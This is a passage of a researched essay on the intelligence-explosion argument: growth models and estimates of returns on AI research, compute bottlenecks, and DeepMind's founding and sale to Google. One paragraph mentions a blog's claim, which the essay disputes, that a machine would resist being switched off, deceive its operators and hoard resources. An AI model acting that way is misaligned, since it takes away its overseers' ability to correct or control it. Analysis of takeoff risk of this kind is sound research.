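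The two men also discussed what makes competitors finish far apart or close together. Hanson thought they finish far apart when a design depends on a few crucial choices, and closer together when information leaks and standards are shared. Information had leaked more easily in farming and industry than in the early history of life, so no single farmer or factory owner had displaced all the rest. So far AI looks more like Hanson's picture. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lead is short only at the present pace of research. If the leader's research ran ten times faster, four months would be enough for more than three years' work at today's pace.

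### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

In 2010 David Chalmers tried to state Good's argument precisely enough for other philosophers to attack it. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
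2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument has the proviso "absent defeaters". He also allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his claim was much weaker than Yudkowsky's fast takeoff.

He supported the second premise by arguing that if people make the first AI by a method they can extend, for instance by writing better programs of the same kind, they can use it to make a better one. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but we can't extend that method to make ever more intelligent children. This argument improves on Good's guess that doubling the cost would be enough, although it assumes that the method does not stop producing improvements just above the human level.

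The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that if one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the machines it can design will also be 10 per cent more intelligent than those the other can design. Repeating this gives unlimited growth. Chalmers admitted that the gains might instead shrink at each step and level off. He thought this unlikely because Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing was working when the subject was new, so his success is little guide to how hard the hundredth improvement would be.

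Chalmers describes several kinds of defeaters. There may be no room for intelligence far above ours, or returns may diminish too fast. A war or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process. People or the machines themselves could lose interest, or somebody could deliberately prevent it. Most of these are questions for historians and governments, but diminishing returns can be modeled with an equation.

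### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the proportionality thesis as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction rate doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

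It grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them the figure was 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay therefore matters as much as the size of the return. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before it benefits from its own ideas resembles Fermi's pile, whereas one that can rewrite its software and run the result the same day has hardly any delay. Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, and he used the pile only to introduce three possible outcomes:

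- *Fizzle.* Steady gains require exponentially more work, so an AI that invests a certain amount of work gets back only its logarithm. A million units of work return about 13.8 units. Adding those to the million and trying again returns 13.8 units as before.
- *Combustion.* Each AI adds a little to an economy of billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
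- *Explosion.* An AI gets back much more than it invests, and quickly enough to reinvest it before anyone else catches up.

Yudkowsky favoured the third, again because of evolution. He thought that if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, it should have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it had not. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns natural selection, which cannot take the easy ideas first as a researcher does. Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem and did not calculate a rate of return, which economists have since tried to estimate.

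### The simplest growth model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. The simplest model of self-improvement is:

dS/dt = k·S^m

The constant *k* only sets the unit of time. The exponent *m* measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. If *S* and *k* are both 1 at the start, the solutions for three values of *m* are:

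| Time | m = 1.5: S = 1/(1 − t/2)² | m = 1: S = e^t | m = 0.5: S = (1 + t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 22,026 | 36 |

If *m* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. If *m* is 1, growth is exponential. If *m* is 0.5, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Solomonoff's 1985 equation, growth is proportional to the square of the community's size, so *m* is 2.

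All three curves start at the same speed, and at *t* = 0.1 they are still within 1 per cent of one another. Estimating *m* from the early part of a trend therefore requires very good data.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a loop that feeds on its own output will almost certainly die out or run away, because steady growth requires diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the model this means that *m* is unlikely to be exactly 1. That is true, but the world could spend a long time in something very like Hanson's combustion even if *m* is only close to 1. With *m* at 1.05, *S* is 2.79 at *t* = 1, compared with 2.72 when *m* is exactly 1, and it does not become infinite until *t* = 20.

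What determines *m*? Let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and suppose that *S* grows as *E* to the power *r*. Every doubling of total effort then doubles the software *r* times. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research, so in suitable units dE/dt = S. By the chain rule:

dS/dt = r·E^(r − 1)·S

Because E = S^(1/r), the term E^(r − 1) equals S^(1 − 1/r), which gives:

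dS/dt = r·S^(2 − 1/r)

So *m* is 2 − 1/*r*, and growth runs away only if *r* is greater than 1. The table's columns correspond to *r* values of 2, 1 and 2/3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the two AIs need 3 months and the four that follow need 4.5, so progress slows. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5, 1.1 and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as the difficulty less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

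The model treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, data for training, and months to complete a large training run. It applies only once AI can do every part of the research. It sets no upper limit on progress, although *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. It also assumes that any number of researchers can work in parallel. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

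### Chollet, Christiano and Thorstad

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, attacked the idea in a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings, and is not a quantity inside a brain that someone could simply increase. He doubted, for example, that a human brain would do well in an octopus's body. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that billions of others made over thousands of years. No person has designed a mind better than their own, so he saw no reason why a single AI should. He added that science already improves itself, and that its progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

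Yudkowsky replied that nobody had claimed an AI would do well in every possible world, only in ours, and that people outperform chimpanzees at a wide range of tasks that neither species evolved to do. An AI can also learn from the books people have written. Chollet's strongest point is that it takes a civilisation to make progress, but a company with enough computers could run AIs on that scale. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present models.

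Chollet's claim that progress is linear would defeat the argument for runaway self-improvement if it applied to *S*, because *r* would then fall towards zero. But he was judging the importance of discoveries, which is a matter of opinion and does not feed back into research in any simple way. The efficiency of AI software does feed back into research, and it has grown exponentially.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, accepted in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that AI would transform the world but expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this would be much faster than any growth in history. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, people will already be using one that is fairly good at it. He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution,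 he argued, was not selecting for the ability to invent technology, so a large, easy gain in that ability could go unused until humans came along. AI developers are looking for such gains, so they are less likely to miss one.

The growth model supports Christiano for software, because even with *m* well above 1, long doublings come before short ones and there is no sudden jump. It is less clear that this early warning would show up in world output. Yudkowsky, debating Christiano in 2021, expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from having much effect on the economy until very late. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how this could happen. AI research can accelerate without output accelerating if AI improves at the narrow skills that improve algorithms while its broader skills lag behind.

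The most thorough philosophical criticism is David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). Thorstad argued that the hypothesis is extraordinary enough to need strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had given any. He also gave reasons to expect a slowdown, including that good ideas become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom had found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

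This is correct, but chips are a poor example for his argument, because they improved far more than eighteenfold over the same period. Forethought reports an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures may be too high, and they count spending on equipment as well as people, so thinking alone would have achieved less. Still, they show that ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1.

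Thorstad also argued that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Cunningham and colleagues use data with the same pattern, in which a roughly 2.7-fold increase in training computing power raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points. But these points are arbitrary units. If each one made researchers 15 per cent more productive, 6.5 points would multiply their output by about 2.5, and linear gains on the index would mean exponential growth in research output. Thorstad was right that the case for runaway self-improvement was thin when he wrote, but whether it is still thin depends mostly on *r*.

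### Estimates of r

A great advantage of *r* is that researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. Most of the figures come from the non-profit Epoch AI, including Ho and Whitfill's and those that Forethought collected.

| Source | What it covers | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
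| Forethought | Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Forethought | Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Forethought | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with published papers as the measure of effort | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, with staff and computing power as the measure | about 0.96 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies | about 1 | – |

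Ho and Whitfill got the two figures for language models by measuring research effort differently, first by counting papers on language and then by using OpenAI's staff and computing power. For OpenAI, they took software efficiency to have tripled every year while computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly than the combined inputs, so *r* comes out just under 1. Neither method is very good. The paper count misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision, and the staff count misses what OpenAI learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

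Forethought started from this sort of evidence. It raised the estimate by up to a factor of two because gains from better training combine with gains from better use of a trained model. It raised it by perhaps another factor of two because most studies measure how much more efficient AI has become and leave out new abilities. That gave an *r* of roughly 1 to 4. It then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 because the stock of computers would not be growing in a software explosion. These adjustments are guesses, and they change the estimate more than the differences between the studies do.

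Chan and colleagues worked out what the higher estimates would mean. The two dozen authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's three figures based on papers and assumed that AI already did all the research. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times faster than now after about a year and a half. By the same arithmetic, software quality would become infinite less than two months later, so the forecast lies close to the point where the equations break down. Chan and colleagues say that the models fail as quality approaches infinity, and that nobody has tested them on growth of more than a few per cent a year.

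Counting intelligence in numbers of researchers is also a problem, because, as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats cheaper AI and more capable AI separately. Cheaper AI does more of the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs all its tasks done, so lowering AI's cost helps less and less as the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

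### Does research need more computers?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went on experiments and other work apart from the final training runs. If AI suddenly supplied millions of researchers, they would have to share the existing computers.

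How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thought and computing power. If it is above 1, cleverer planning can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that below 1, a software explosion would require new ideas to come so easily that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which they found fairly implausible.

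They then tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, easily high enough for an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinkers are useless without extra experiments.

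The two answers come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of possible full-size experiments constant. The study is valuable mainly for showing that it matters whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which is still unknown. There is some evidence that they can. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithms brought larger gains at large scale than at small. If future ones do too, researchers with a fixed stock of computers might discover excellent methods but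 lack the computing power to use them.

Even a real bottleneck might allow large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, considered an elasticity slightly below 1 and found that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. This limit rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but progress at that speed would still fit thirty years of advances into one. Ho and Whitfill tried an elasticity of exactly 1, which has no such limit. Since about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on computing, they cut every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, and all of them fell below 1.

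Training time is the other physical delay. A large run can take three months or more, and adding researchers will not make it finish early. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. They could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. However, gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make better models, and nobody knows whether enough would be left.

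Cunningham and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by asking whether the loop is strong enough now. They combined an *r* of about 1 with the link between training efficiency and the capabilities index. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from AI over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, which works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is too high, so the loop seems to have been too weak so far, although they think it is getting stronger.

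Their threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, which they put at threefold a year based on a 2024 study. They also list a newer Epoch AI estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent that the engineers' reports imply.

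## DeepMind: the idea reaches scientists and investors, 2006–2014

DeepMind's founders had none of these estimates when they started the company in 2010. But one of them, Shane Legg, had included Good's argument in his 2008 doctoral thesis, and their main early investor was already paying for conferences about the argument.

### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and soon found a rich supporter in Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the payments company PayPal and now ran an investment firm. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 that winter and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. In May the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford University. It held one every year until 2012, in the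 Bay Area or New York.

The Summits brought the institute's ideas to people who would never have read Yudkowsky's mailing lists. The speakers in 2007 included Ray Kurzweil; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; and Rodney Brooks, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT. Their participation made the subject more respectable, though it didn't mean they agreed with the organisers. Legg listed these speakers in his thesis as a sign that people were starting to take advanced AI seriously.

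Thiel spoke in 2007 too, and again in 2009. The journalist Hal Hodson reports in his 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* that Thiel told the 2009 audience his greatest fear for the future was the Singularity arriving too late, not a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. By then the institute had decided that safety had to come first. Thiel, its best-known donor, accepted the premise but wanted the machine soon, as Good had in 1965.

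### A formula for intelligence

Legg, a New Zealander, did his doctorate at IDSIA, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the inventor of the Gödel machine, sat on his examining committee. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had built on work from the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff, who also proposed the "infinity point". Solomonoff had found an ideal way to predict a sequence of data by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter added actions and rewards. His theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every program that might be running its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it.

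If AIXI was the most intelligent agent possible, Legg reasoned, the theory behind it could also be used to measure other agents. He and Hutter published the measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and it became the centre of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any situation a computer could simulate, from guessing coin tosses to playing chess. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all such environments, with simpler ones counting for more because each extra bit of *K* halves the weight.

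Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that collected 60 per cent of the reward in the two simpler ones and nothing in the third would score about 0.094. A specialist that collected all the reward in the third and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. The measure thus rewards generality, as Legg wanted, and gives almost no credit to a computer that can only play chess.

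Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. After DeepMind opened, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a usable test. Their paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used a sample of environments instead of summing scores across all of them. They argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build it would have no reliable way to measure progress.

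The weights are harder to defend. If the rules of chess take a thousand bits to write down, learning to play perfectly adds almost nothing to an agent's score, while a trivial guessing game can add a lot. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a simple environment. Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because Occam's razor helps an agent guess which world it is in, and we would need a separate argument to show that simple worlds should count most in a test of intelligence.

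The measure also takes the rewards as given. An agent with a nearly perfect score would achieve its goals in almost any environment, whether or not anyone else wanted it to. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning when he stopped believing that intelligence brings morality with it.

### What the thesis says about an explosion

Legg turned to the consequences in his last chapter. Like Good, he argued that computers aren't bound by the brain's physical limits. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer could use 10 megawatts, and the wires on a microchip carry signals 4 million times faster than the brain's. He described three ways people might build an intelligent machine: scaling down a theory such as AIXI, simulating a brain, or evolving a program artificially. He declined to say how likely any of them was to work, and claimed only that it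 wasn't obvious they would all fail.

Legg wrote that once somebody had convincingly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful machine would certainly follow soon. He quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, though without the condition that the machine be docile. He argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", which could bring great prosperity or some kind of nightmare, and that because moral ideas had always developed more slowly than technology, even a small chance of such a machine was reason to start preparing. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on this, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

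Legg's thesis is excellent evidence that a DeepMind founder took the premise seriously before he had a company to promote. However, tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, exaggerates the thesis by saying it ends with a warning that a machine would resist being switched off, deceive its operators and hoard resources. Legg makes none of these arguments in his closing discussion, which is a short plea for other scientists to study the subject.

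The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes Legg's thesis as award-winning. The institute had therefore noticed him by the time he moved to London.

### Dates and odds

Since about 1999, Legg had been predicting that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December 2009, he still gave 2025 as the single most likely year. The average of his estimates was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would happen between 2018 and 2036.

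He no longer thought computing power was the main obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, so the question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Here he relied on neuroscience. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things and repeats what brings reward. Researchers told him they would understand that system within ten years. The cortex was much harder to understand, but he guessed that within a decade artificial neural networks would be good enough to do its job.

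The researcher Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when other experts disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Two years later he said his forecast had not changed, but in a 2011 questionnaire he gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. His 2009 range was much narrower, with only a small chance of a date after 2036. The middle of his forecast has been much more stable. He still gave even odds by 2028 in December 2025, for what he now calls "minimal AGI", according to Frontier Voices, an archive of statements by AI leaders.

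Legg's forecast worried him because he didn't expect safety research to be ready in time. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London, and Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On the last slide, Legg imagined the early 2020s, with many groups working on brain-like AI, the most promising of them getting access to the largest supercomputers, and still no practical theory of Friendly AI.

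In the 2011 questionnaire he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He said the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or might be 50, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He suspected that the people who had built a human-level machine would first scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would probably start to improve itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement could go very fast, or could prove impossible because even the best algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. His thesis had given him some reason for caution, since it showed that any very general prediction algorithm has to be complicated.

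Legg believed that an intelligence explosion was possible and dangerous, but he was much less sure of it than Yudkowsky. His writing helps explain why he worked on building AI anyway. In 2009 he wrote on his blog that the Singularity Institute was relying on a single, centrally coordinated and provably correct design, and that this approach would almost certainly fail. He thought the institute should act more like a venture capital firm and back several promising teams. He added in 2011 that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. Ben Goertzel had made much the same case for building early systems. Both arguments have the same weakness, because a team that learns about safety by building AI also brings forward the date by which it needs to know how to make AI safe.

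### Hassabis goes to San Francisco

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Legg had recently given a talk there on the singularity. Hassabis, a chess prodigy from north London, had written the hit computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager and later started a games studio, Elixir. Its main project was meant to simulate a country with about a million citizens, but the version it released in 2003 covered a single city. Hassabis closed the studio in 2005 and took a doctorate in neuroscience. His best-known paper showed that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences.

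Hassabis had wanted to work on AI long before he met Legg. On a trip to Japan in 1997, he told a board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. According to Hodson, a friend from Cambridge recalled that Hassabis already had a plan at 20 for what he needed to do first. Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours, presents him as wanting AI mainly as an instrument for understanding the universe. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, also stresses that Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist. Much of this account rests on his own recollections, but the trip to Japan and the studio fit it well. He would probably have tried to build general AI even without Good's argument.

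The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims and had worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. Hassabis reportedly put the idea to him over a game of poker. Suleyman had no technical training. In Mallaby's account, he was motivated by health, fairness and getting useful things to people quickly.

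DeepMind's founders needed money for a project that most investors would have thought absurd. Legg wrote in 2009 that researchers trying to build AGI often left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, and in August 2010 he got one. His talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", was the first public mention of DeepMind, whose logo appeared in the corner of a slide. Hodson calls the talk an alibi, because Hassabis's real aim was to get a minute with Thiel.

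DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, and Hassabis officially founded the company on 15 November 2010. Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel. The most likely reason is that few other rich people would have considered AGI a sensible investment, and Thiel needed less persuading because he was already paying for a conference on the Singularity. This makes the premise important to DeepMind's founding, even if Hassabis himself cared more about physics. An institute that had come to see haste as dangerous had also introduced a competitor to the investor who provided most of its money, and Sam Altman later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded.

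### The other investors

The investment fund of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. That stake was worth roughly $6 million at the price Google paid. Accounts of DeepMind's early days often name Tallinn alongside Thiel, but Tallinn has said that he took no part in the first round.

Tallinn's motives were probably closer to Legg's than to Thiel's. In the winter of 2010–11 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000, and by then he was arguing with sceptics about the dangers of AI. His 1 per cent stake in DeepMind was too small to let him direct the company, but it could help him get to know the people who ran it. It could also make him a lot of money, and the investment alone doesn't show which mattered more to him.

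Elon Musk also invested. In a television interview in June 2014, he said he had done so to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might turn out to be dangerous, and not for the return. He was recalling his motives fairly soon after Google had bought the company.

Thiel wanted the technology to arrive sooner, while Musk and probably Tallinn were worried about what it would do. Their money had the same effect on DeepMind's research despite these different motives.

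### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Like Good's "last invention", this rests on the idea that a machine capable of general intellectual work would make most other research projects unnecessary. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems.

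Hassabis's list leaves out computer design, which Good's 1965 argument depended on. DeepMind's mission doesn't need a feedback loop. If AI research stopped permanently at a machine as capable as a good scientist, a company that could run a million copies of it could still work through the list. The mission, which doesn't mention self-rewriting code or danger, is closer to Good's 1959 lecture, in which people hand every problem of science and technology over to machines.

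The mission alone is therefore weak evidence that the founders expected an intelligence explosion. But it is also what they would probably write if they expected one and preferred not to alarm anyone. Hodson reports that DeepMind was careful about publishing partly because it did not want to scare the public with the prospect of AGI.

### Brains and games

Hassabis told the Summit that researchers had been trying to build AGI in two unpromising ways. Some wrote down the rules of thought by hand, but he said the mind was too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's physical network, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He wanted to copy the brain's general methods instead. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays the day's experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them. DeepMind's programs later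 learned in a similar way from stored records of their own play.

Legg liked neuroscience for a related reason. He saw each discovery about the brain as a hint that ruled out many possible AGI designs. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but if the brain relied on it, it could clearly be part of a working design.

DeepMind's programs learned by playing games, which are self-contained, keep score and run much faster than real life. Games also suited Legg's definition of intelligence, since a program that can learn many different games is doing well in many environments. In his Halloween talk he had described a scaled-down version of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock, simple mazes and a form of Pac-Man without being told how to play any of them well. Two years later he said that human-level AI would be getting close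 when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and apply what it had learned in one game to another. At the end of 2013 DeepMind announced a program that had learned seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score.

DeepMind spent its first years on programs that could not write code, whereas Yudkowsky had planned in 2000 to start with programming tools. DeepMind's choices make sense for anyone who wants to build general intelligence, and expecting an intelligence explosion adds little to the explanation. But the choices don't count much against that premise either. Legg thought people would build the first general machine and scale it up before self-improvement began, so a company that expected an explosion could reasonably start with Pac-Man.

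DeepMind's later game-playing systems improved by learning from their own output. One became the strongest chess player in history after nine hours of playing against itself. Each version gave the next a better opponent to learn from, which created a feedback loop. But the program was getting better at chess, not at designing chess programs, and people had written its learning method, which stayed the same throughout.

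### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million according to Hodson, or $650 million according to Mallaby. Early investors earned a return of about 5,000 per cent. Hassabis didn't have to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. Its co-founder Larry Page was also sympathetic, and had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

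Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, according to a person familiar with it. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Neither company published the members' names, but another source told Hodson that all three founders were among them. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so its terms are known only through anonymous sources.

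If they described it correctly, the agreement is the clearest sign in DeepMind's early business dealings that its founders took their own talk of AGI seriously. Most founders who sell a company want to keep some independence, but these founders bargained to stop the buyer from having sole control of an invention that did not exist and that most experts thought was decades away. This fits Legg's warning about absolute power. It doesn't show that the founders expected an intelligence explosion, because a machine that matched people at all intellectual work would be powerful enough to justify the same precaution.

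The agreement had two weaknesses. Somebody had to decide when a technology counted as AGI, and until then Google owned an ordinary subsidiary. DeepMind also came to depend on its parent for the money to pay its staff, so a legal right to control AGI was not worth much to it. In 2017 it charged other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, £54 million for its services and still lost £282 million.

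DeepMind's health work showed how easily the company's arrangements could change. Suleyman had set up a panel of independent reviewers to oversee the health division, which handled hospital patients' data. In November 2018 Google created its own health division and moved DeepMind's main health team into it, and the panel ended. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had otherwise interfered little.

DeepMind spent several years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Suleyman, whom Mallaby describes as an estranged co-founder, left and later became head of Microsoft AI. In April 2023, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. Hassabis runs the combined company, Google DeepMind, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist.

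## OpenAI: fear of a fast takeoff and the choice to compete, 2014–2019

In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Superintelligence", a book about what may happen once machines can do all the intellectual work people can. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both read it. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. By the end of 2015, he and Musk were co-chairs of OpenAI.

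### Bostrom's equation

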